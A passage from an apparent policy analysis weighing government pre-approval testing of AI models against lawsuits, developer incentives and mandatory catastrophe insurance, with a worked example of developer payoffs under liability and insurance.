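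Sexton argues that the government already decides case by case which models may stay on sale, as its action against Fable 5 showed, and that a law would make those decisions more predictable. He wants any block on a model to be temporary and reversible where possible, and officials to explain their reasons as openly as they can. People who defend critical infrastructure would get new models first. He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States checks before they reach the public. The comparison with cars does little for his case, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator tests samples afterwards.

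Castro's main objection is delay. Developers replace their models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Supporters of testing reply that a law can set a deadline. OpenAI would also let developers release minor updates without a new evaluation. A deadline reliably limits delay, but it weakens the test when CAISI is overloaded, which was Khan's objection to OpenAI's version. Carpenter's findings on drugs suggest that reviewers might also approve models hastily to meet the deadline. Extra staff would reduce both problems and cost little compared with what developers spend on training.

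In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) objects that established companies can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than startups. He does not doubt that Altman is sincerely concerned about safety, but thinks economists had little reason to be surprised when the head of a leading company asked for licensing.

Lawmakers could answer this objection by exempting developers below a threshold or by funding the tests publicly. A threshold based on a developer's revenue protects small companies but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability covers that company, which then has to pay for the tests. Public funding relieves it of that cost, as in the last column of the table of profits, but passes the cost to taxpayers. It also covers only the tests, so a startup would still have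 to pay the staff who prepare the model and fix the faults that testers find, and cover its expenses during the weeks when it has nothing to sell.

Castro and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warn that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. Sexton shares this concern, which is one reason he considers licensed private verifiers instead of an agency. Published criteria and court appeals would make favouritism harder but would not prevent it. Rejecting pre-approval does not prevent it either, since the government suspended Anthropic's models in June without any approval law.

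Castro also argues that a mandatory standard would burden American developers while foreign companies kept publishing open models. A law can require foreign sellers to pass the same tests, but it cannot stop a determined criminal from downloading an open model. The critics are largely right on this point, so the case for a national standard has to rest on the harm it prevents and the protection it gives careful developers before equally capable open models appear.

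Lyons also argues that a certificate of safety might give people false confidence. Researchers can estimate a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but an AI model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests, and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. Sexton agrees that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". But a test can show that a model helps people break into computers, and a regulator can act on that result without claiming to have ruled out every other danger.

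Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on developers' own incentives, which he thinks worked when Anthropic restricted Mythos. He expects court cases to show over time which practices cause injuries, and industry standards to develop from those cases. This could work well for frequent, limited harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, because courts would learn from them only after they had happened.

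### Insurance as an alternative

Insurance could strengthen the effect of lawsuits by making developers pay for risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make accidents more or less likely. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if developers bought more insurance but did not fund the research.

An insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect their work, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. But an insured company has less to fear from an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

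In the earlier liability example, the non-compliant developer expected to lose only 0.5, because it was worth much less than the harm it might cause. Full insurance would cost at least 10 (a 10 percent chance of causing 100 in harm), so the developer will not buy any voluntarily. If the law requires full insurance, the developer's payoff from skipping safety work while its rival complies falls from 6.5 to −3. If safety work cuts the chance of harm to 1 percent, the premium can fall to 1, and a developer that complies alongside its rival gets 5 (6 − 1).

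A law could also forbid developers to sell a model without insurance. Insurers would then act as certifiers, because a developer that no insurer accepted could not sell its model. Unlike the garages in New York, an insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for some of the damage.

Trout concludes that developers and insurers are unlikely to produce this result without government intervention. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes, and insurers competing for customers have sometimes charged too little for the risk. He suggests a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic harm and encourages the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer it owns alone. He thinks a broad mandate with low limits on cover would work less well.

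An insurer can run out of money, so a catastrophe larger than its reserves would leave victims unpaid and the developer undercharged. Disasters that have never happened are also hard to price. If the leading developers owned the only insurer, they could raise their rivals' costs by charging entrants high premiums or refusing to cover them. A mandate would therefore need rules on how the insurer sets premiums and when it must cover entrants.
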